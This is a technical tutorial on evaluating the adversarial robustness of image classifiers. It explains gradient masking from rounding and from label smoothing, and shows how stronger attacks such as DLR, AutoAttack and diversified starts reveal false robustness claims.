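For deep image classifiers, the evidence comes mostly from attacks, because exact input margins are infeasible to compute. If accuracy under PGD rises after a change of loss, the decision boundary may have moved away from the data, or PGD may have become worse at finding it. The attack is quite likely to fail here because PGD follows the gradient of a loss on the logits, and a new training loss changes the size of the logits.

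Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that supporting a claim of robustness means showing that no attack succeeds, and that one successful attack refutes it. A sound test therefore starts with the standard attack and then removes the reasons it might have failed, one by one.

### Train a comparison network

The test compares the network with a second one that differs only in being trained with the original loss, usually hard-label cross-entropy. Architecture, data, optimiser and training length all affect the decision boundary, so if any of them differs, a change in robustness can't be attributed to the loss. If the new method also trains on adversarial examples, the comparison network must too. Training each network from several random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

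The tester should choose the norm and the perturbation budget before seeing any results, and record clean accuracy for both networks. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so if a network with 80% clean accuracy scores 79% under attack, either it is almost perfectly robust or the attack was very weak.

### Check the gradients before trusting an attack

Using the earlier expression for 1/p_y, the hard-label loss is

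L = log(1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_y)), summed over all classes j other than y

Differentiating the logarithm divides the derivative of each term by the whole sum, which is the same as multiplying it by p_y. Since p_y exp(z_j − z_y) = p_j, the gradient with respect to the input is

∇L = Σ p_j ∇(z_j − z_y), summed over the same classes

An attack that climbs the gradient of the cross-entropy loss moves the input towards the boundary with each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the gradient shrinks as the logit margin M grows.

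A small gradient does not weaken the usual L-infinity attack, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry and raises or lowers the pixel's value by a fixed step. A gradient of 10⁻²⁰ produces the same step as a gradient of 1. But a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero does not change, because zero has no sign. L2 attacks usually divide the gradient by its length, which also removes the scale, unless the code adds a small constant to the length and that constant is larger than the length itself.

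Standard software can round the correct class's part of the gradient to exactly zero at logit margins that trained networks can reach. It computes this part as p_y − 1. In single precision (32-bit), adding anything below about 6×10⁻⁸ to 1 gives 1. With two classes, 1 + exp(−M) therefore rounds to 1 once the margin M passes 16.6, and p_y − 1 becomes zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the corresponding limits as 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and 36.7 in double precision. In bfloat16, the correct class's part can disappear at a confidence of only 0.996. If nine wrong classes have equal logits, the limit in each format rises by log 9, or about 2.2.

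The wrong classes' terms stay nonzero at much larger margins, because the software computes exp(z_j − z_y) without adding it to 1. In single precision they become zero at a gap of about 88 on hardware that rounds the smallest numbers to zero, and about 104 on hardware that keeps them. At margins between 17 and these values, the attack follows Σ p_j ∇z_j, which raises the wrong logits but no longer lowers the correct one, so the attack can move in the wrong direction. At larger margins the whole gradient is zero.

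In the two-class example with the score multiplied by 10, the logit margin at (1, 0.5) is 50 and the exact gradient is about −2×10⁻²² times (30, 40). Both components are negative, so a sign-based attack that used the exact gradient with a budget of 0.8 would reach the boundary, which requires a budget of 5/7. But in single precision the correct class's contribution to the gradient rounds to zero, and B contributes nothing because its logit is constant. The computed gradient is therefore zero, so the attack never moves the input, which wrongly appears robust at every budget.

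Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same failure in a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.3% clean accuracy. With L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.031, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by constants up to 1,000, which does not change the decision boundaries, made PGD far more effective. The defence's accuracy was 79.67% under an improved version of PGD that used the original cross-entropy, and 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

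The logit margins of both networks, and the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero, are therefore worth recording before running any attack. Barron and colleagues propose a software fix that computes the correct class's gradient as minus the sum of the other classes' gradients, which avoids adding a tiny number to 1. This should help attacks on inputs with logit margins between 17 and 88, although they tested the fix only in training.

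The rounding error could also weaken the comparison network. In their experiments on small networks learning modular arithmetic without weight decay, it triggered a sudden rise in the loss that cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while training with the repaired loss reached 85%. Hard-label training pushes margins towards the limit where this error occurs, so rounding could partly explain a poor baseline.

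### Attack the logits instead of the probabilities

An attack can use a different loss from the one used in training. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven losses on MNIST for attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class. The best loss was the largest other logit minus the target's logit, with negative values set to zero. Attacks using it succeeded on every image in their average-case test, while attacks using the same formula on softmax probabilities succeeded on 44%. Cross-entropy attacks also succeeded on every image, but their average L2 perturbation was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit loss.

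For attacks that accept any wrong class, the corresponding loss is max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y. Its gradient is ∇(z_j − z_y), where j is the wrong class with the largest logit. This gradient does not contain the factor p_j, so high confidence does not shrink it. It still scales with the logits, and an extreme enough rescaling could make it underflow too.

Croce and Hein remove the scale by dividing by another difference of logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

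DLR = −(z_y − max z_j) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where the maximum is over the wrong classes, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant multiplies both by the same factor. Logits of 50, 10 and 0, with the first class correct, give −40/50 = −0.8. Dividing them by ten gives −4/5, the same value, although the cross-entropy rises from about 4×10⁻¹⁸ to 0.025. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correct prediction and becomes positive once the prediction is wrong. It needs at least three classes.

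The choice of attack loss can change the reported robust accuracy by several percentage points. Across 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, Croce and Hein found an average of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the plain logit difference and 48.53% with DLR. All three attacks used the same improved version of PGD, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.

Another remedy is to divide the logits before applying cross-entropy. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on an attack that divides the logits at each step by the current gap between the top two, so the scaled gap is always 1. The attack treats the divisor as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. The paper replaces 1 with the value that maximizes the leading term of the gradient, which is about 1.28 with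 two classes and about 2.1 with nine tied rivals. This changed robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points in the paper's tests, so scaling the gap to 1 seems to be enough.

On most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity attack, dividing the logits in the attack's loss lowered robust accuracy by 2 to 3 points compared with plain cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues attribute the stronger attack to smaller rounding errors. But dividing the logits also changes how much each rival class contributes to the gradient, so rounding may not be the whole explanation.

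### Aim at every wrong class, from several starting points

Because of the factor p_j, an untargeted cross-entropy attack pushes the input mostly toward the wrong class with the largest logit, and an attack using the plain logit loss pushes it only toward that class. The nearest boundary can belong to a different class, as in the earlier example of two wrong classes trailing by 2 and 5. A targeted attack picks one wrong class t and raises z_t − z_y. The tester repeats it for each wrong class or, if there are many, for those with the highest logits.

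In Croce and Hein's targeted DLR loss, the numerator becomes z_y − z_t, and the denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in place of the third-largest. With the original denominator, the loss would be constant whenever t is the class with the third-largest logit.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a targeted attack that tried nine target classes reduced accuracy more than an untargeted attack with five random starts in 35 of 36 cases. In one case, it reduced accuracy to 35.93%, compared with 48.41% for the untargeted attack. Some of the advantage may come from making nine attempts instead of five. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was usually stronger.

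The attack should be run from several starting points, because gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum of the loss where the class has not changed. Carlini and Wagner restart from random points around the original image, within the distance of the nearest adversarial example found so far. When the maximum perturbation size is fixed, the starting points should be spread throughout the allowed region. An image counts as robust only if the attack fails from every starting point.

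### Add attacks that need no gradients from the network

If a new loss has damaged the gradients, an attack that doesn't use them should reveal the problem. Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, using only the network's output scores. It is usually weaker than gradient-based attacks when the gradients are undamaged. For example, it left 53.10% accuracy on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network where the targeted DLR attack left 44.28%. But on another CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack left 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for targeted DLR and 39.99% for cross-entropy.

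As another check, the tester can attack the hard-label comparison network and try the resulting images on the new one, since networks trained on the same data often fail on the same perturbed images. This attack should use a logit loss, because the hard-label network may also have saturated probabilities. Carlini and Wagner made such images more likely to transfer by continuing the attack until the target logit exceeded all others by a chosen amount. They used these images against defensive distillation, a defence that changes the softmax temperature.

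Adversarial images made on one network carry details specific to that network, so their failure to fool another network is only weak evidence that the other is robust. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) therefore perturb images against the network under test and use a second network, whose gradients are reliable, only to help rescale the logits and choose directions.

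### Measure distances as well as accuracy

Two networks can both have 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 even though one has decision boundaries twice as far from the data. Minimum-distance attacks show such differences by searching for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. The resulting bounds on the input margins also give an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget.

Carlini and Wagner minimise the size of the perturbation plus c times the attack loss. They choose the constant c by binary search, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value. This method is more sensitive to small gradients than sign-based PGD because the size penalty can outweigh them. With cross-entropy as the attack loss, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 1/2 near the closest adversarial example, so no fixed c worked throughout the optimisation.

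The distances a minimum-distance attack finds need to be checked as carefully as robust accuracy. On the defence where Square Attack did best, one such attack, FAB, left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%.

### AutoAttack and the tests beyond it

AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of Croce and Hein, combines several of these remedies with fixed settings:

- improved PGD on untargeted cross-entropy, with 100 steps and no restarts
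- improved PGD on targeted DLR, with nine target classes
- targeted FAB, also with nine target classes
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries to the network

An image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 defences without random components, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of the four. The robust accuracy it found was never more than 12 points above the lowest found by any single attack, while the cross-entropy attack's figure was once 89 points above it.

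Results labelled AutoAttack do not always come from the same attacks. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) describes a version with untargeted DLR and FAB attacks, and calls the version with targeted forms of both Targeted AutoAttack. Results from different versions aren't directly comparable.

In a 2025 comparison by Yu and colleagues, their 100-step attack, which takes less computation than AutoAttack, nearly matched it on one network but was much weaker on another. On a strong CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 65.95% under their attack and 65.87% under AutoAttack. On a network trained by the margin-maximising method of Ding and colleagues, accuracy was 47.05% under their attack and 39.76% under AutoAttack, and none of the other five single attacks they tried brought it below 47.05%. A single rescaled attack is useful during development,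 but these results don't support using it alone for a final claim.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists a best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure for each defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends designing an attack around each defence, starting from why it might still be vulnerable. For a change of loss, the tester would ask how the new training loss affects the logits near the training data and choose an attack loss that still has a useful gradient there.

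Custom attacks can have bugs too, as *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) warns. That study found very little robustness in a defence whose gradients looked meaningful to people. To test an attack, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) plants adversarial examples in the defence and checks whether the attack finds them. If the attack misses the planted examples, its failure to find others is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

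The evaluator should also check that each successful adversarial example lies within the perturbation budget, has valid pixel values and still fools the original network after rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Some used non-differentiable steps or random transformations, but masking can also arise by accident, such as through numerical instability. Most of the following signs come from their list.

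- Accuracy rises with more steps. An attack that keeps its best point cannot do worse by continuing from where it stopped. If longer runs also use smaller steps, a slight rise is possible, but a large one suggests that the gradients mislead the attack. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, saw accuracy rise from 64.0% at 10 steps to 74.8% at 20 in a network that fell to almost zero under varied starting points.
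- A weaker attack beats a stronger one. A single gradient step should not beat many steps, and transferred images or random search should not beat an attack with full access to the network. Sampling 100,000 random points within the budget should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- Accuracy stays above zero at huge budgets, or stops falling as the budget grows. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, for which only one class can be correct. At a budget of 1, the attacker can submit any image at all.
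- Many gradients are exactly zero. A sign-based attack cannot move those pixels, whatever its budget.

A sign of false robustness is a reason to run a better attack, but it doesn't prove that all the robustness is false. On several adversarially trained MNIST networks, for instance, Square Attack found more adversarial examples than the gradient attacks did, but most of the measured robustness remained.

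The absence of all these signs is even weaker evidence, since a defence can show none of them and still fail against a stronger attack. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds random noise inside the network and had passed all five of the 2018 tests. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under 10-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 samples of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise.

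A change to the training labels can mask gradients without any noise. Naseer and colleagues trained a network on single-step adversarial examples with label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Increasing the smoothing alone raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from zero to about 75%. They found that recent defences with smoothed labels generally passed the 2018 tests but lost much of their accuracy under the guided attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls its checklist of common flaws "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

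### An invented evaluation

Suppose a researcher trains two CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in their loss and tests them on 1,000 images at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The hard-label network has 95% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. The network with the new loss gives these invented results.

| Attack on the new network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| One gradient step on cross-entropy | 55% |
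| PGD on cross-entropy, 10 steps | 58% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, 100 smaller steps | 63% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, 100 steps, budget of 1 | 52% |
| Transfer from the hard-label network | 41% |
| Square Attack | 34% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, logits divided by the top-two gap | 19% |
| Targeted DLR, nine classes | 8% |
| Targeted DLR, nine classes, ten starts each | 5% |
| All attacks combined | 4% |

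With the new loss, robust accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 0% to 63%, but this overstates the improvement. Accuracy went up with the number of steps, and a single step lowered it more than 100 did. Square Attack and transferred images also lowered accuracy more than PGD, even though PGD had full access to the network.

With a budget of 1, the attack could have submitted any image, yet 52% of the images were still classified correctly. The researcher inspects the gradients and finds that they are exactly zero on 520 images, the same ones the attack failed on, so PGD never moved them.

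Dividing the logits gives the attack usable gradients again, and accuracy drops to 19%. This is below the 34% under Square Attack, as is usual when the gradients are usable. Targeting each class lowers accuracy by another 11 points, so the highest-scoring wrong class often did not have the nearest boundary. Extra starts lower it by 3 more points. Accuracy under the combined attacks is lower than under any single one because different attacks succeed on different images.

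The remaining 4% is weak evidence of a gain, since a better attack might remove it. The researcher therefore runs a minimum-distance attack on both networks. The median input margin is 0.9/255 for the hard-label network and 1.4/255 for the new one. At a budget of 1/255, the hard-label network still classifies 44% of images correctly, and the new one 61%. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on this difference is only about 2 percentage points.

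The new loss may therefore have moved the boundary a little. But both measured margins are upper bounds on the true margins, and the bound for the new network may be looser because its gradients were harder for the attack to use. The researcher still has to train both networks from more seeds and design an attack for the new loss. If the difference remains, the results would support a claim of improved robustness at 1/255, but would give little support for one at 8/255.

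## Label smoothing and penalties on large logits

Label smoothing changes only the training targets, moving part of the probability from the correct class to the others. This gives the logit margin a finite optimum, so confidence stops rising. Under PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, smoothed networks keep up to 75% accuracy where hard-label networks keep none, but stronger attacks remove nearly all of this advantage. Penalties that shrink the logits directly have given similar results.

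### A finite optimum for the logit margin

With K classes and a smoothing factor α between 0 and 1, the target probability is 1 − α + α/K for the correct class y and α/K for every other class. For ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01.

Let M_j = z_y − z_j be the gap between the correct logit and the logit of a wrong class j. Cross-entropy equals log Σ exp(z_k) − Σ q_k z_k. Since the targets add up to 1, the second sum is z_y − (α/K) Σ M_j, which gives the form of the loss that Fu and colleagues analyse:

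L = log(1 + Σ exp(−M_j)) + (α/K) Σ M_j, with both sums over the wrong classes

The first term is the hard-label loss, which falls as the gaps widen. The second term rises in proportion to the gaps, so it penalises large margins. The derivative with respect to one gap is

∂L/∂M_j = α/K − p_j

and it is zero when the probability of each wrong class equals its target. The correct class then has probability 1 − α + α/K. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their logits, so the optimal gap is the same for every wrong class:

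M* = ln((1 − α + α/K) / (α/K))

The loss is convex in the gaps, so this point is the minimum. For ten classes, M* is ln 91 = 4.51 at α = 0.1 and ln(0.19/0.09) = 0.75 at α = 0.9. Fu and colleagues measured the approximate range of the logits in CIFAR-10 networks trained with different smoothing factors.

| α | Optimal confidence | M* | Measured logit range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (never reached) | infinite | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
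| 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

The measured ranges are only slightly wider than M*, and their positions also fit the theory. The gradients p_k − q_k sum to zero over the classes, so the loss doesn't push the average logit up or down. If that average is zero, a gap of 0.75 puts the correct logit at 0.67 and the others at −0.07.

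Heavy smoothing makes confidence useless as a probability unless someone rescales it afterwards. At α = 0.9, a network can classify 95% of its inputs correctly while its confidence is near 0.19.

Some papers define the smoothing strength as the total probability taken from the correct class, which is α(K − 1)/K. With ten classes, a strength of 0.4 under that definition corresponds to an α of about 0.44.

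This derivation determines the gap at the training inputs and does not involve the slope. Smoothing makes a network more robust only if it reduces the slope by a larger factor than the gap.

Smoothing rewards a small slope near the data. A gap either above or below M* raises the loss, so the ideal output is a plateau at M* over all the inputs of a class. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, found that a smoothed CIFAR-10 network produced much more consistent logits, with a range of about 1.2 compared with about 20 for the hard-label network. But a plateau can end anywhere, so the slope at the data can be tiny even when the boundary is close, as in the hyperbolic tangent example.

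### The case for a gain in robustness

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, argue that smoothing improves robustness and propose several ways to distribute the probability α taken from the correct class. If q′ is the distribution that receives it, training on the smoothed labels is equivalent to adding

α (y − q′)·z

to the hard-label loss of each example, where y is the hard label as a vector. Standard smoothing spreads the probability evenly over the wrong classes. "Adversarial" smoothing gives all of it to the class with the lowest logit, which is the choice that raises the loss most, and penalises the gap between the correct logit and the lowest. "Second-best" smoothing gives it to the strongest wrong class, so the penalty is α times the logit margin itself. A fourth version interpolates between the standard and adversarial ones.

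They offer two explanations for a gain. The first is that smoothing penalises both overconfident and badly misclassified points more heavily, which forces the boundary into regions with little data. But under standard smoothing, their own formula gives badly misclassified points a smaller penalty. With two classes and α = 0.1 as defined above, smoothing adds 0.05M to the loss, which raises it from 0.007 to 0.257 at a margin of 5 but lowers it from 5.007 to 4.757 at a margin of −5. The second explanation is that smoothing reduces the difference between the gradients of the logits. Their condition for a successful attack has 1 in the numerator where the first-order formula has the logit gap, so it includes the benefit of a smaller slope but not the harm of a smaller gap.

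Their theoretical example uses linear classifiers, whose robust accuracy has an exact formula, on two classes with Gaussian features of unequal mean and variance. Adversarial smoothing gave higher robust accuracy, especially for small α, than the Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate on clean inputs. With unlimited data and full optimisation, smoothing would give the same decision boundary as the Bayes classifier, so the gain must have had another source, such as a limited sample or incomplete training. The boundaries would match because the score w·x, signed by the label, is Gaussian and the smoothed loss is convex in it. For a given mean score, the expected loss is therefore lowest when the variance is lowest, and the weights that achieve this are proportional to those of the Bayes classifier.

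Their experiments cover MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Some of the largest gains were on MNIST with LeNet, a small convolutional network. The table gives accuracy under the basic iterative method, which is PGD started from the clean image, and under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Smoothing strengths follow the second convention.

| Training on MNIST | Iterative, budget 0.2 | Iterative, budget 0.4 | Carlini-Wagner |
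|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 11.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Standard smoothing, 0.005 | 81.7% | 81.5% | 2.2% |
| Standard smoothing, 0.4 | 39.8% | 16.5% | 5.8% |
| Second-best smoothing, 0.4 | 23.9% | 7.2% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial training | 94.0% | 49.8% | 44.2% |

Moving half a percent of the target probability off the correct class raised accuracy under the iterative attack by 70 points at a budget of 0.2. Doubling the budget lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is a sign of gradient masking. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, this network was no more accurate than the one trained on hard labels. Second-best smoothing did well against Carlini-Wagner but badly against the iterative attack at the larger budget. When each training method is judged by its worst result, adversarial training was far ahead. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, standard smoothing raised accuracy under Carlini-Wagner from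 1.5% to as much as 15.9%, but Goibert and Dohmatob acknowledge that they ran too few iterations of the attack and that more would have broken the networks.

### Adding Gaussian noise

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, first examined how adversarial training works. Using the first-order ratio of logit gap to slope, they found that adversarial training shrinks both the gap and the slope, but the slope much more. They then tried to produce the same effect with less computation, either by shrinking the gap with smoothed labels or by logit squeezing, which adds β times the norm of the logits to the loss.

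Neither label smoothing nor logit squeezing was effective until the researchers also added random Gaussian noise to the training images. Smoothing alone reduced the slope, but it also collapsed the logit gap, and robustness fell slightly. On MNIST, against 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 0% with smoothing alone (α = 0.2), 11.75% with noise alone and 76.81% with both. Accuracy with squeezing rose from 0% without noise to 79.13% with it, compared with 93.20% for adversarial training.

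A second-order expansion suggests why the combination does more than either part. If the inputs receive noise of standard deviation σ, the expected loss of a two-class network rises by about

½ σ² ‖∇M‖² p_y(1 − p_y)

where ∇M is the slope of the logit margin in the L2 norm. Noise therefore penalises the slope, with a weight that depends on confidence. At a hard-label margin of 15, p_y(1 − p_y) is about 3×10⁻⁷, and the penalty has almost no effect. At the smoothed optimum for α = 0.1 it is 0.0475, roughly 150,000 times as large, and the network can't escape it by raising its logits.

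This could plausibly produce a real but limited gain, because noise changes an image in a random direction, while an attacker chooses the worst one. For example, if a linear score responds equally to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 changes the score about 15 times as much as typical noise with a standard deviation of 30/255.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide residual network trained with logit squeezing (β = 10) and noise of 30/255 had 90.49% clean accuracy and 52.30% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for an adversarially trained network. Nine random restarts lowered the squeezed network's accuracy under PGD to 49.86%. Raising the number of steps to 1,000 lowered it to 40.94%, below the adversarially trained network, as Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge. A network trained with label smoothing and the same noise had 53.93%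 accuracy when PGD maximized the cross-entropy, but 40.68% when it maximized the logit difference.

Shafahi and colleagues checked for gradient masking. An attack with no limit on perturbation size reduced accuracy to zero, and plots of the loss around eight images looked smooth along two random directions. But two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space are weak evidence about the path an attack would take, and the drop in accuracy at 1,000 steps shows that the 20-step attack had stopped much too early.

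They also report that the smoothed network did better against transferred images, with about 72% accuracy compared with 63% for the adversarially trained one. But their source network was itself adversarially trained, and perturbed images transfer best between networks with similar training. Summers and Dinneen tested both kinds of source. Against images from an adversarially trained source, their smoothed network had 75.6% accuracy and their adversarially trained network had 58.0%. Against images from an ordinary source, the accuracies were 66.7% and 69.8%, respectively.

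### Stronger attacks on a smoothed network

Fu and colleagues tested label smoothing without noise on WideResNet-34-10, a wide 34-layer residual network, using CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose noticeably once the smoothing factor α passed 0.3 and peaked at 0.9, so they used 0.9 from then on. Choosing α by PGD accuracy may have favoured the network on which PGD fails most. They also trained a network adversarially for comparison.

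| Attack | Smoothed labels | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| One gradient step | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| PGD on the logit margin, 20 steps | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| Multi-targeted PGD, 18 starts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, 100 steps | 6.86% | 49.35% |
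| PGD with diversified starts, 20 starts | 0.15% | 49.13% |

Under the first five attacks, the smoothed network appears far more robust than the adversarially trained one. The last three attacks break the smoothed network but barely affect the adversarially trained one. Of these three, multi-targeted PGD aims at a different wrong class from each starting point. Auto-PGD is Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD. (Fu and colleagues list this result as AutoAttack, but they ran only Auto-PGD, one of AutoAttack's four attacks.) The diversified attack, the most effective, first moves the input so that its logits change in a random direction, then increases the loss.

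The success of the Carlini-Wagner attack in the L2 norm also depended on its starting point. With a budget of 140/255, the smoothed network's accuracy was 37.83% when the attack started from the original image and 8.49% when it started from a black one. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 43.14% and 42.12%, respectively.

In a transfer test, which used no gradients from the smoothed network, PGD images were made on a hard-label network. The smoothed network classified 8.15% of them correctly, and the adversarially trained network classified 85.15% correctly, close to its clean accuracy. Most of the perturbations that fool the hard-label network therefore fool the smoothed one too. Smoothing made those adversarial examples harder to find from the network's own gradients but did not remove them.

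### Gradients that mislead without vanishing

Rounding can't explain this failure. In the gradient of a cross-entropy attack, the weights on the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, which is 0.81 at the smoothed optimum for α = 0.9. The gradient is therefore too large to be lost to rounding, and dividing the logits would not help.

The gradient's direction is less useful to the attack. All nine wrong classes have a probability of about 0.09, so the attack follows the average of nine directions. If the logits also sum to zero at every input, as the measured ranges suggest, that average is exactly the direction that lowers the correct logit fastest, regardless of which wrong class has the nearest boundary. An attack on the logit margin targets the wrong class with the highest logit, but when all nine logits are almost equal, the highest is a poor guide to which boundary is close. This may be why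 targeting each class in turn lowered accuracy from about 74% to 25%.

It doesn't account for the rest, since varied starting points lowered accuracy much further. A gradient describes the loss only at the current point, and on a strongly curved surface it can point towards a small local peak. Suppose the gap between the correct class and a rival along one input direction is

g(t) = 0.75 + 0.2t − t³

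and the attacker may choose any t from −1 to 1. At the clean input, t = 0, the gap is 0.75 and the slope is 0.2. To reduce the gap, the attack lowers t and comes to rest near −0.26, where the gap is still 0.72. More small steps only bring it closer to that point. The boundary lies on the other side, at about 0.98. An attack that starts anywhere above 0.26 reaches it, which a random start does 37% of the time, so ten random starts would all fail only about 1% of the time. Multiplying g by a constant changes none of this.

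In *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021) also base a diagnostic on curvature. They observe that robust networks have loss surfaces with little curvature, and use this to propose a measure of robustness and of the strength of adversarial examples, along with a check for masking based on black-box attacks. They conclude that smoothing with Gaussian noise does not make a network more robust. By their measure, some false defences performed up to 32% worse than in earlier evaluations. Their datasets included CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a restricted version of ImageNet.

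Why smoothed labels produce such a surface remains unclear. Fu and colleagues say they did not find the cause, and Summers and Dinneen call the mechanism elusive. One possible cause is the plateau that the loss rewards. When the output is nearly constant around the data, the sign of the gradient depends on small irregularities in the output, which may be unrelated to where the boundary is.

### Logit squeezing and logit pairing

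Logit squeezing came from work by Kannan and colleagues in 2018 on logit pairing, which penalises the squared difference between the logits of two inputs. Clean logit pairing applies this penalty to two randomly chosen training images. The two often belong to different classes, so the penalty reduces differences between logits that classification needs to keep apart, and therefore favours small logits. Adversarial logit pairing adds the penalty to adversarial training and applies it to an image and its adversarially perturbed version.

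Summers and Dinneen show that the adversarial version contains a squeezing penalty. If f and f′ are the logit vectors of the two images,

‖f − f′‖² = ‖f‖² − 2 f·f′ + ‖f′‖²

The middle term rewards similar logits, and the outer two penalise large ones. A network can also lower the whole expression by scaling down all its logits, without moving the decision boundaries. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial logit pairing cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding plain logit squeezing to adversarial training gave slightly more than half the improvement that pairing gave under 10-step PGD. Adding squeezing to pairing made the results worse.

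Stronger attacks showed that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing make adversarial examples harder to find by gradient without making the network robust. They also showed that the outcome of a PGD test on such networks depends heavily on the test's settings. These findings cast doubt on the squeezing results of Shafahi and colleagues, whose attacks were still becoming more successful when they stopped.

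Adversarial pairing did somewhat better because it builds on adversarial training. Summers and Dinneen report that Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) found it gave no robustness on ImageNet under attacks with many steps. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.03, Summers and Dinneen's own paired network had 48.3% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD, compared with 45.2% for adversarial training alone. Under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from output scores, the figures were 46.1% and 45.4%. They ran SPSA on 1,000 images, which gives each figure a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the 0.7-point difference could be chance.

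### The gain that survives

Summers and Dinneen also trained a network with smoothing alone. Its accuracy under PGD was 41.7% at 10 steps, 34.4% at 20 and 7.2% at 1,000, and its accuracy under SPSA was 8.9%. The hard-label network had 0% accuracy under all of these attacks. Retaining 7% accuracy would be useful for a method that adds no training computation, but they report no attack with deliberately diversified starting points, which reduced the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' network to 0.15% (15 of 10,000 images). Accuracy with smoothing was also much lower on other datasets, at 1.3% on SVHN and 0.2% on CIFAR-100 under 20-step PGD.

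Their transfer test gave a milder result than that of Fu and colleagues, with the smoothed network reaching 66.7% accuracy on images from a hard-label network. But those images transferred poorly in general, since a second hard-label network still classified 26.8% of them correctly. Smoothing may offer some protection against an attacker who has no access to the network and uses a weak method, but it doesn't reliably protect against one who can choose the method.

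Label smoothing alone gives image classifiers essentially no robustness gain against the published attacks at a budget of 8/255. A small shift of the decision boundary could still show at much smaller budgets, but neither group compared smoothed and hard-label networks there. Combining label smoothing with noise has a better theoretical case because it penalises the slope directly, but its best results come from attacks that had not converged.

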